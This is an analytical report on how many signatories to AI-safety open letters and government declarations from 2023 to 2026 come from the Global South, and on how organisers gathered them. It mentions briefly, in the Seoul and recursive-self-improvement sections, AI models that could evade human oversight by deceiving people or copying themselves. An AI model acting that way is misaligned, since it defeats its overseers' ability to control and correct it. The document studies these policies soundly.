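Prominent people in China also signed. The institute named Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Peng Zhang, apparently the head of the AI developer Z.ai. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* added Ya-Qin Zhang, also at Tsinghua, and noted that they signed as competition between the United States and China intensified. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were already working with Western scientists as founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

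The table lists the 32 people named in the institute's October newsletter or in the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the website now dates to March 2026. The count leaves out the institute's own leaders. At least 15 of the 32 are American, and none is from the Global South. Organisers pick such names for publicity, so the table is better evidence of whom the institute wanted readers to notice than of who signed. The full list presumably includes people from developing countries.

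The release describes a "growing global consensus", but the accompanying poll covered only American adults, 64% of whom wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

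*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. It repeats the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence and adds many others, such as off-switches, labels on AI-generated content, protection of children from manipulative chatbots, and criminal penalties for executives in some cases of serious harm. It also opposes AI monopolies and legal personhood for AI.

Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that a coalition drafted the Pro-Human AI Declaration in workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Evangelical leaders, rabbis and groups founded by parents also endorsed it. Unions were absent from the extinction-risk statement, so the declaration reached people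 whom earlier organisers had missed.

But those people were overwhelmingly American, and so was the intended audience. Aguirre said the declaration would guide a movement of "ordinary Americans". Pollsters tested the principles on 1,004 likely US voters, and the institute was already running an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in five states.

Anyone can endorse the declaration on its own page, and the checks seem light. The copy from May 2026 has about 900 individual entries, but nearly fifty are repeats. Edson Prestes, a Brazilian professor who also signed the Global Call, appears four times. The endorsers include a 12-year-old and a seventh-grader, and one entry listed as an organisation is called Self. The institute's list of open letters does not show the total number of signatures.

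About 45 of the individuals have a recognisable affiliation in the Global South, and half of those are in Brazil. Fourteen work or study at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Porto Alegre, where Prestes teaches. Colleagues and students there probably passed the text around. Without these fourteen, the Global South's share would fall from about 5% to under 4%.

The first 185 entries include no one who is clearly from the Global South. The first such signatory is Carlos Javier Regazzoni of the Argentine Council on Foreign Relations. K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, is more than 500 places down, between a German digital marketing manager and an American business leader, although his former office would probably have qualified him for a place near the top.

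The organisations are listed in a similar order. None of the first fifty is identifiably from the Global South, but about ten further down are, including the University of Rwanda, the Brazilian civic group Derrubando Muros and the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law. The true number could be somewhat higher, since many of the later organisations are tiny consultancies that are hard to trace.

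### Wider support at home and abroad

Between 2023 and 2026, the institute's coalition became much broader within the United States. The pause letter's early list consisted mostly of academics and people in technology. The 2025 statement added well-known conservatives and progressives, and the declaration added unions, churches and parents' groups. There is no sign that support broadened across countries in the same way.

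The positions of the names are more informative than the shares in the table, which come from different parts of three lists and so don't form a proper trend. The first southern signatory is 47th on the early pause letter list and about 186th on the declaration. The best-known Chinese signatories of 2025 are missing from the declaration, whose only clear Chinese endorser is the founder of a Beijing law firm. By contrast, 11 of the 25 people named in the superintelligence release also endorsed the declaration, including Bannon, Beck and Rice.

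Only one of the Global Call's 16 southern organisations, the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, endorsed the declaration. The subject matter does not seem to be the obstacle, because the declaration has principles on children's safety and privacy, which are central to the work of several of the 16. The other 15 may have disliked some of the 33 principles, but more likely nobody asked them to join what the declaration's organisers presented as an American movement.

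Foreign publicity had little effect on this. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn covered the launch in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), but the list has only one person with a clear Pakistani affiliation, a computer science professor at Forman Christian College.

An American focus is reasonable for a campaign that wants American laws, especially as many of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. Bringing Bannon and Rice together may do more to persuade Congress than adding ten professors from ten developing countries, but it doesn't make the coalition more global.

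### Why a large total says little about geography

Suppose a petition has 1,000 signatures, 100 of them from the Global South. A popular American video then brings in another 99,000, of which 1,900 are from the Global South. The petition now has twenty times as many signatories from the Global South, but their share has fallen from 10% to 2%, which a reader could not tell from the total of 100,000 alone.

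The totals are also small relative to national populations. If about one American in 2,500 had signed the superintelligence statement, they would account for all 134,015 signatures. The total alone therefore cannot rule out that every signatory is American, though nobody believes this.

Some organisers already collect signatories' countries. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a separate mass petition for the same text, appeals to "people everywhere" and requires each signatory to give a country. The Center for AI Safety also requires a country in Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition for a global slowdown of AI that it plans to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Neither page shows totals by country, though these would not reveal anyone's identity. Team Human's country menu appears to start on "United States", so people who leave it unchanged could inflate the American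 figure.

The Future of Life Institute could also estimate the mix of countries by asking a random sample of signatories. If 400 people chosen at random from the list gave their countries, the southern share among them would usually be within five percentage points of the share for the whole list. The sample would be far more informative about the mix than another 100,000 signatures, provided that most of those asked replied.

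## Civil society letters of 2026, including those led from the Global South

The organisers of the earlier lists worked mainly from North America, Europe and China. In 2026, coalitions based in the Global South published their own texts on how to limit AI, as did international human rights groups. These texts can help show whether southern organisers find more southern signatories, and whether they want the same limits as the earlier organisers.

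| Text | Date | Who stands behind it | What is known about where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement to the UN dialogue on AI | 3 July 2026 | Two coalitions, with 45 and 26 member organisations | The 26 are in Africa, Asia and Latin America; the 45 are mostly southern |
| Statement on recursive self-improvement | 24 September 2026 | Three organisers of AI safety campaigns and events, with AI governance experts | No figures by country |
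| Call for a moratorium on frontier AI | 29 September 2026 | More than 60 organisations and experts | Several regions, including at least one group in Nigeria |
| MAP-AI letter | 2 October 2026 | 80 endorsers, later 84 | "Primarily" in the global majority |

The last column is based on how the organisers and their members describe themselves. This is weaker evidence than counting names under the counting rule, and it cannot be used to calculate a share for either the narrow or the wide count.

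### The joint statement to the UN dialogue

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of civil society groups that work on digital rights, published the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* three days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. They argue that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy. By their account, a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in the Global South do the badly paid work of training models and supply minerals, land, energy and water.

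CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) sets out the coalitions' five demands. The first is an end to "AI extractivism", their term for development that takes labour, data and resources from the South and returns little. The second is to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI policy, a principle from environmental agreements that all countries share a duty but rich ones carry more of it. In practice, the coalitions want international commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and models that people in the South would run themselves.

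The third demand is the closest to a red line. The coalitions want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights, and they give spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and remote biometric recognition as examples. They also want governments to adopt a proposed UN treaty that would hold transnational corporations accountable for abuses. The last two demands are for data rules that leave room for national development and for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded network of computing centres open to researchers from developing countries.

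Most of this has no equivalent in the statements discussed so far. The two southern coalitions want limits on AI, but also money, computing power and a say in the rules.

The coalitions criticise American and Chinese corporations in the same sentence. But Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, a report for the Third World Network in Penang, contrasts American deregulation with a Chinese government vision of global collaboration and shared benefits. Lean also cites a web traffic analysis by the think tank RAND, in which American language models received about 93% of visits in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%. The dominance the coalitions object to was therefore mostly American at that point, at least among users.

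### Who belongs to the two coalitions

The Global South Alliance has 26 members in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE. That is ten more than the 16 southern organisations on the Global Call's front page, although the narrow count would exclude a member in Singapore, for example.

The Forum is harder to classify because some of its members are probably northern. CADE reports that the Forum describes itself as 45 organisations from the Global South, but the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that belongs to the Forum, describes the members as southern organisations "and their allies in the Global North". Some members may also belong to both coalitions, so between 45 and 71 organisations back the statement.

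Coalition membership is also weaker evidence of support than a signature. A coalition can publish a statement without asking each member to sign it, and a member that disagrees with one of the five demands may not bother to object. At least one member, CIPESA, which works on technology policy in East and Southern Africa, openly supported this statement by republishing it and writing that it reflected concerns from CIPESA's own research.

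The Alliance seems to have grown out of a smaller Southern Alliance, which five non-profits formed in early 2023 to influence the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. The five were Data Privacy Brasil, the Aapti Institute in India, the InternetBolivia Foundation, KICTANet in Kenya and Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria. Of these organisations, only Paradigm Initiative later signed the Global Call.

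### What the Global South Alliance would prohibit

The Alliance also wrote to the UN dialogue separately. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is more specific about limits than the joint statement. It asks governments to draw red lines, and to work out how moratoriums would operate in practice, for AI systems that are incompatible with international human rights law. Its examples are mass surveillance and AI-enabled violence against women, including sexual deepfakes made without the victim's consent.

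The moratoriums in the Alliance's own text would cover development, sale, procurement, deployment and transfer across borders, while the joint statement's version covers only sale and use. A company could comply with a ban on sale and still build the system for itself.

The mention of borders reflects the Alliance's worry that companies will test or deploy harmful systems wherever protections are weakest, a problem that rich countries are less likely to have. CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, which summarises a submission from the Alliance, uses the term "ethics dumping" for trying out experimental systems in countries without safeguards. If the European Union alone bans a surveillance tool, its maker can still sell it in a country with no data protection authority. The Alliance's members therefore have a practical reason to want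 international red lines, whatever they think about superintelligence.

Some of the Alliance's examples would fit easily into the Global Call, whose organisers also mention mass surveillance and sexual images as possible subjects for red lines. But the Alliance's seven pages of priorities do not mention extinction, superintelligence, engineered pandemics or loss of control. The closest they come is a request for human oversight of high-risk systems.

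The Alliance has its own priorities for safety testing. It wants developers to publish their test conditions, their systems' known limitations, and failure rates broken down by language and gender. It also wants funding for institutions in developing countries to test systems before anyone uses them in welfare, health, policing or migration. These measures would also matter for the dangers AI safety researchers worry about, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language the developer barely tested.

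Southern organisations are not simply opposed to limits on AI, and the Alliance has used the term "red lines" in asking for them. The Alliance takes no position in either of its texts on limiting the training of the most powerful models, so it is unclear whether it would accept such limits.

### The call for a moratorium on frontier AI

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide stop to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI, which they define as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, joined the call with other members of IFEX, an international network of organisations that defend free expression. *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The figure of 60 comes from the headline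 of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

The signatories want governments to impose the moratorium and start negotiating a binding agreement, companies to stop work at once, and investors to pause their financing and disclose what they already hold. The moratorium would end only when five conditions had been met:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against internationally agreed standards for safety and human rights, and the models have working means of containment and shutdown.
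2. Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, failed tests and the steps they took afterwards.
3. Companies have a legal duty to find and prevent human rights and environmental harm throughout their supply chains, and their executives can face criminal liability.
4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control.
5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

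The new moratorium goes far beyond the 2023 letter's pause of at least six months and has no end date. Its definition includes no technical threshold, so regulators would have to decide which models could cause "severe or widespread harm", and developers would probably argue that theirs could not.

The signatories give an unusually mixed set of reasons. They cite experts who warn of an existential threat to humanity, and in the next sentence they list fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth. Critics of the extinction-risk statement said in 2023 that talk of extinction distracted from harms of this kind. The signatories include groups that have campaigned on such harms for years, and these groups use both arguments to support the same demand.

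The Global Call's organisers left out the word "extinction" for fear of putting organisations off, but more than 60 organisations and experts have now signed a text that raises the existential threat directly. They may have accepted it because the threat takes up only one sentence and is attributed to experts, so the organisers could still be right that a text leading with extinction would put organisations off. The mood had also changed by September 2026. The signatories treat the AI companies' own warnings as an admission that safeguards are falling behind, an argument that was harder to make when the organisers drafted the Global Call.

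The call reached at least one southern organisation, Media Rights Agenda, that had not joined the Global Call. Media Rights Agenda describes the other signatories as national, regional and international organisations and individuals "from around the world", which is too vague for a count. A network like IFEX has members in many developing countries, so the southern share could well be higher than on the extinction-risk statement, but this is a guess.

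### Limits on recursive self-improvement

Five days before the moratorium call, CeSIA and The Future Society, two of the Global Call's three organisers, published a narrower demand with AI Safety Connect. The three groups used the 2026 session of the UN General Assembly to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

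The letter opens with concerns close to those of the Global Call. The organisers recall that researchers have warned for more than a decade that advanced AI could escape human control. They add threats to international security, the manipulation of people including children, and systematic human rights violations. Both texts combine a technical worry with subjects familiar to children's charities and digital rights groups.

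There appears to be no breakdown of this list by country, so it is unclear whether it has a larger share of signatories from the Global South than the Global Call. The organisers call the text both a "civil society statement" and a statement from "AI governance experts", and these descriptions suggest different answers. On the Global Call, the southern share was about three times as high among organisations as among the initial individual signatories. The new list's southern share could be higher if the organisers went back to the media and digital rights groups of 2025, but probably is not if they mainly approached experts they already knew.

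The demand for limits on recursive self-improvement has spread beyond AI safety organisations. The fourth condition in the moratorium call is that governments prohibit recursive self-improvement that could outrun people's ability to contain it. Media Rights Agenda in Lagos has therefore endorsed a limit that many people would associate with researchers in San Francisco or London. There is no evidence that the two groups of organisers coordinated their texts, although both texts appeared in the same week.

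### The MAP-AI letter

The October letter, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, comes from Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI), a project run by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative. The Global Network Initiative is an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics based in Washington, so the letter was only partly led from the Global South. MAP-AI started before the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026.

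Eighty civil society organisations, academics, technologists and other experts had endorsed the letter by 2 October. They welcome the warnings from AI company leaders and employees, but insist that these should reinforce, not displace, older concerns such as biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers, surveillance, environmental harm from data centres and unlawful military uses.

The letter's endorsers want governments to base their rules on international human rights law, justify them well, draw them narrowly, and enforce them with due process. They want companies to follow existing standards, such as the UN's principles on business and human rights. Internationally, they prefer an "ecosystem" of overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. Their main recommendations don't include a moratorium or a list of red lines.

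This sets MAP-AI somewhat apart from the other texts. The moratorium's signatories want a binding international agreement on frontier AI, and the two southern coalitions want quick adoption of a binding treaty on corporations. MAP-AI's endorsers also warn that urgency should not get in the way of open, democratic lawmaking, because hurried rules can favor the companies or give governments too much power. A digital rights group whose government already uses security laws against journalists has good reason to worry about giving governments more power. The moratorium's signatories could answer that a slow process also favors the companies, which keep building in the meantime.

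*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), also from the people behind MAP-AI, compared recent positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

### Four open letters compared

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the MAP-AI letter with three others from the same months. It gives useful figures, but it was written by one of the parties, as Jason Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative.

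| Letter | Organisers | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Employees of AI companies, with two non-profits | 1,386 |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, September | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers | More than 200 |
| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | Researchers at two American think tanks, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 |
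| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, October | MAP-AI | 84 |

All four groups are responding at least partly to the speed of AI development, and all want independent oversight. All except the company employees also call for shared standards. MAP-AI's endorsers add that assessments work better when companies, civil society and researchers develop the framework together.

The letters differ more in whom they address and what they ask for. The employees asked the US government to help "buy time" for security measures and oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that they also want internationally coordinated tools that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. The evaluators set out what would make outside testing of AI systems credible, and the think tank researchers also focus on evaluation. MAP-AI addresses governments, companies and the UN, and starts from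 the rights of the people AI affects.

Pielemeier notes that relatively few people signed more than one of the four letters and sees this as a sign of a serious lack of coordination. The overlap is small partly because of who could sign each letter. *Pacing the Frontier* is a letter from employees of frontier AI companies, who account for more than three quarters of all the signatures on the four letters. Hardly any of them would be candidates to sign a letter from academics and civil society groups in the global majority.

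The southern coalitions coordinated quite well with each other. After the Geneva meeting, five coalitions, including MAP-AI, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, jointly wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which includes shared recommendations for later dialogues. The gap in coordination is between these coalitions and the people who build or test AI systems.

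The letter with the clearest majority from the Global South is also the smallest of the four, with 84 endorsers, less than 5% of the combined signatures. A journalist or official who judged the letters by number of signatures would pay it the least attention.

### Do southern organisers find southern signatories?

MAP-AI probably drew more support from the Global South than the Global Call did, with a list about a fifth as long, although the evidence is rougher than for the earlier lists. Pielemeier describes MAP-AI's 84 endorsers as "primarily global majority-based". If that means more than half, at least 43 of them are based in the global majority. The Global Call has 35 people and organisations from the Global South among the 392 entries in its two main tiers and its list of organisations.

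The comparison has two weaknesses. "Global majority" has no fixed boundary and can include China or Singapore, which the narrow count leaves out. Pielemeier, who has an interest in presenting the project as diverse, also gives no figure. Even so, the share would have to be far below half to come near the Global Call's 9%.

The joint statement is weaker evidence on this point because it comes from a coalition for southern organisations. The coalition's membership shows that such organisations exist and can agree on a text, but not that they would respond to an open invitation.

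Nine organisations based in the Global South are named in connection with these texts: the five founders of the 2023 alliance, CIPESA, Media Rights Agenda, the Delhi centre that co-leads MAP-AI, and IT for Change in India, which helped convene the Global Digital Justice Forum. Of these, only Paradigm Initiative signed the Global Call. The other eight have an obvious interest in AI policy and are easy to find, and several belong to coalitions that had asked for moratoriums or red lines by the autumn of 2026.

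Some of the eight may have been invited and declined. A group can want to ban facial recognition and still dislike a text that begins with AI surpassing human abilities, or a signatory list that includes dozens of Google employees. But opposition to limits in general is unlikely to explain their absence. The simpler explanation is that the Global Call's small team did not reach them in the short time before the launch.

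The southern texts circulated through coalitions whose members already had websites and regional contacts, whereas organisers of the earlier statements passed drafts between researchers or worked through lists of prominent people. APC and IT for Change had brought the Forum together for a strategy meeting in Johannesburg well before the joint statement. APC published both the joint statement and the MAP-AI letter on its site, and CIPESA shared the statement with readers in East and Southern Africa. An earlier call to action from the Forum was issued in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Korean and Bulgarian, and had more than 70 endorsements.

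An organiser who wanted signatures from the Global South could probably get more from one conversation with such a coalition than from months of separate emails. The coalition would probably ask for changes to the text in return.

### Southern demands and human rights demands

The joint statement's complaints about surveillance, weapons and concentrated power have close parallels in the moratorium call, whose signatories include international organisations. The MAP-AI letter also objects to the exploitation of data workers. Human rights groups in London or New York would recognise nearly all of these complaints, so the letters don't quite fit a division between a South concerned with present harms and a North concerned with future ones. The Global South Alliance and the Center for AI Safety differ partly because human rights campaigners and AI researchers have different priorities, even within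 the same city.

Other demands do seem to arise from conditions in developing countries. The joint statement calls for rich countries to help pay for AI infrastructure in the South, and for a public computing facility that southern researchers can use. The Alliance wants tests in neglected languages and protection against companies that move risky experiments to places with weak laws. None of the other 2026 letters has a similar request for money or computing power among its main demands.

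These demands could conflict with a moratorium on frontier AI. If a "CERN for AI" trained large, capable models, it might fall under the same prohibition as OpenAI or Anthropic, and countries that are behind would have to stop before they had caught up. A public facility could avoid the conflict by concentrating on smaller models for local languages, medicine or farming. The two coalitions object to high-risk uses and to who controls the technology, but they don't ask anyone to stop building AI altogether. An organiser who wants the coalitions to support limits on the most powerful models would have to explain what would happen to the computing power the coalitions are asking for.

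## Declarations signed by governments

Only governments can impose a moratorium, which the groups behind the civil society letters of 2026 can only request. Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations of their own about advanced AI, most of them at international summits. Their signatories are easier to count than those of the open letters because each state has a single affiliation and a known location.

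The table covers five declarations and a shorter call from September 2026. It leaves out the European Union, which joined several of them, and the African Union Commission, which signed in Paris in 2025, because neither is a state.

| Declaration | States | Global South, narrow count | Global South, wide count | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 8 (29%) | 12 (43%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
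| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | 8 (30%) | 12 (44%) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement on inclusive AI, February 2025 | 58 | 17 (29%) | 19 (33%) | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 92 | at least 31 (34%) | at least 39 (42%) | Apparently | Apparently | Apparently |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 | 3 (15%) | 7 (35%) | No | No | No |
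| Paris Call, November 2026, Canadian list | 6 | 0 | 1 (17%) | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026, Dutch list | 9 | 1 (11%) | 2 (22%) | No | Yes | No |

The New Delhi figures are minimums. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to developing countries, counts 92 signatory countries as of March 2026. UNCTAD classes about 52 states as developed. Even if all of them had signed, along with China, Singapore, Türkiye and the six Gulf states, that would make 61 signatories, leaving 31 in the narrow count. The narrow count's real share is probably well above a third, since it would be odd if Belarus, Monaco and San Marino had all signed.

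These shares are far higher than those on the lists of individuals, and the Bletchley share is about seven times that of the extinction-risk statement. The shares are still below the roughly 69% that a declaration signed by every UN member state would have, because about 133 of the 193 members are in the narrow count.

### How the hosts chose whom to invite

The British government kept the Bletchley summit small, with 28 countries including the host. It does not appear to have published a rule for choosing them, but it seems to have deliberately invited countries from different regions. The eight countries in the narrow count are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa, Brazil and Chile in Latin America, and India, Indonesia and the Philippines in Asia. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended inviting China by arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading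 AI powers.

Every country that attended the Bletchley summit signed the declaration, so the 29% share of signatories from the Global South mostly reflects which countries Britain invited. If Britain had invited ten more developing countries, most would probably have signed too.

The Seoul summit is close to a natural experiment in how the guest list affects the southern share of signatories. South Korea and Britain co-hosted its two main sessions on consecutive days. At the first, held by video, leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed on a declaration. None of the ten countries is in the narrow count, and only Singapore is in the wide count. Ministers met the next day, and 27 countries signed their statement, eight of them (30%) from the Global South.

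The Paris summit in February 2025, which France chaired with India, was open to more countries than Bletchley. Participants came from more than a hundred countries, of which 58 had signed the statement by the end. A country's absence from this list is therefore more informative than its absence from Bletchley's. The two most conspicuous absences were the United States and Britain. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

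The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to take place in the Global South. According to the South Centre, it had over half a million in-person participants and delegations from more than a hundred countries and international organisations. The South Centre argues that earlier high-level AI events helped to marginalise many developing countries' priorities, and that the New Delhi summit put those priorities at the centre.

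### What the signatories agreed about severe risks

The Bletchley signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and about keeping these models in line with human intentions. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reports that they gave the developers of these "frontier" models an especially strong responsibility for safety.

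The ministers in Seoul were more specific and discussed thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples were models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. These are close to three of the five red lines that scientists had agreed on in Beijing two months earlier.

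At the 2025 Paris summit, the signatories instead gave priority to wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, jobs, competition and energy use. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on threats to reliable information, but they did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm.

"Secure and trusted AI" is one of the New Delhi declaration's seven themes, which also include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. The main safety product is a framework for sharing technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices. Separate voluntary commitments for AI companies cover how people use AI and how well systems work across languages and cultures. The commitment on languages and cultures resembles what the Global South Alliance wanted from safety testing, but neither commitment limits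 what companies may build.

### Do texts about access attract more southern governments?

The first three rows of the table do not show the southern share of signatories rising as the subject moves from severe risks to access and development. On the narrow count, the share was 29% at Bletchley, 30% in Seoul and 29% in Paris, and on the wide count it fell by about ten percentage points in Paris.

The number of southern governments signing rose from eight at Bletchley to 17 in Paris in 2025, but their share stayed flat because the number of EU signatories rose even faster, from six to all 27 members. Without EU members, the narrow share rises from 36% at Bletchley (8 of 22 states) to 55% in Paris (17 of 31).

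Leaving out the EU members is debatable. Each is a separate state and signed for itself, so the headline share is correct. But these governments coordinate their foreign policy and met at a summit in Paris, so they did not make 27 independent decisions. The adjusted figure is probably better for judging how much interest the text attracted outside the EU.

The New Delhi declaration fits the expected pattern more clearly, since even its minimum share is higher than those of the first three. This is partly due to its size, because the number of rich countries is limited and any list of 92 states must include dozens of poorer ones. The declarations about access also had broad invitations, and five declarations are too few to show whether the subject or the invitations had more effect on who signed.

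The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence against the idea that governments in the global South avoid texts about severe risk. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and four other developing countries signed its warning of catastrophic harm when almost nobody had asked them to sign anything similar. However, the declaration also recognised the digital divide and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, so these governments could have signed mainly for those passages. Signing also created no legal duties, and refusing would have been awkward for a government that had agreed to attend the summit.

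The Seoul ministers' statement makes that reply less convincing. Seven of the eight southern governments that signed at Bletchley, all except Brazil, signed again, and Mexico joined them, even though the new statement was more explicit about weapons and loss of control. It also covered innovation and inclusion, so the sceptic's point partly stands, but the returning governments had six months to reconsider and evidently saw no reason not to sign.

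Six of them (Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) then signed in Paris too, most likely because such governments want both subjects covered and will sign most reasonable texts they are offered. China is less predictable. It signed at Bletchley and in Paris but not in Seoul, although it took part in the ministers' meeting there.

### The call that leaders arranged by text message

In September 2026, severe risks returned to the top of some governments' agendas. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a short call just before the high-level week of the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, has three demands:

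- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

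The leaders recruited one another directly. Støre had been in close contact with colleagues abroad, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre texted Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in."

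They describe the wider effort as the work of "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers". That fairly describes who started it, but the signatories are more mixed. The presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan make up the narrow count of three (15%), and Bahrain, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates bring the wide count to seven (35%). The choice between the two counts matters more for this declaration than for any other.

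The signatories also differ in rank. Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, while nearly all the others signed through a president or prime minister. Finland signed through both, so the organisers counted 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a release from the President of the Republic of Finland. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21, so one more may have joined overnight.

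Stanciuc also pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. India's absence stands out because it had signed the declarations at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Of the eight southern governments at Bletchley, only Kenya's signed the September call.

The others may be missing because of how the organisers gathered names, rather than because they had lost interest in severe risks. The organisers campaigned by text message, so they reached leaders whose numbers they already had. Norway's prime minister, for example, can probably reach Canada's leader more easily than Nigeria's. The recruitment of researchers for the extinction-risk statement three years earlier seems to have relied on existing contacts in much the same way.

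### The Paris Call and its two lists

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. About fifty people took part, many of them by video, including heads of government, company executives and researchers. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, as Stanciuc reported.

Of the declarations with a broad set of commitments, this one focuses most on severe risk. The signatories want common methods for evaluating advanced models, with a focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Developers promise shutdown mechanisms that would also cover training and internal use. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers, and all parties agree to share information about serious incidents. The declaration offers little specifically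 for developing countries beyond the hope that evaluation methods and results will become more accessible "across different regions".

The first six signatory states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). None is in the narrow count, and only Bahrain is in the wide count. All except France had signed the September call, and these five make up roughly a quarter of the governments that Støre and Stubb brought together for it. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which also signed that call, are not among the six.

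The ten companies that also signed come from North America, Europe and Japan, and none are Chinese. The civil society signatories include Yoshua Bengio's Montréal organisation LawZero and the French think tank Ifri.

The declaration is open to new endorsements, and some may have come almost at once. The version on Government.nl, dated 10 November, lists nine states as having signed the day before. The three extra names are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Sierra Leone would be the first country from the narrow count to sign, giving that group a share of one in nine.

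The two official lists conflict, and there are reasons to trust each. The Dutch page is later, and it includes "verification" among the areas where the participants want quick results, as does the French presidency's text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian page omits the word, so it may reproduce an earlier draft together with an earlier list. On the other hand, the Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Canadian list includes, and Stanciuc still reported six states on the evening of 10 November.

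Nine seems somewhat more likely than six, because a foreign ministry has little reason to invent the agreement of three other governments. In a page headline, the Office of the President of Sierra Leone also reports President Julius Maada Bio calling for stronger cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in global governance. This is consistent with Sierra Leone having signed but does not prove it. There is no sign of further additions by early December.

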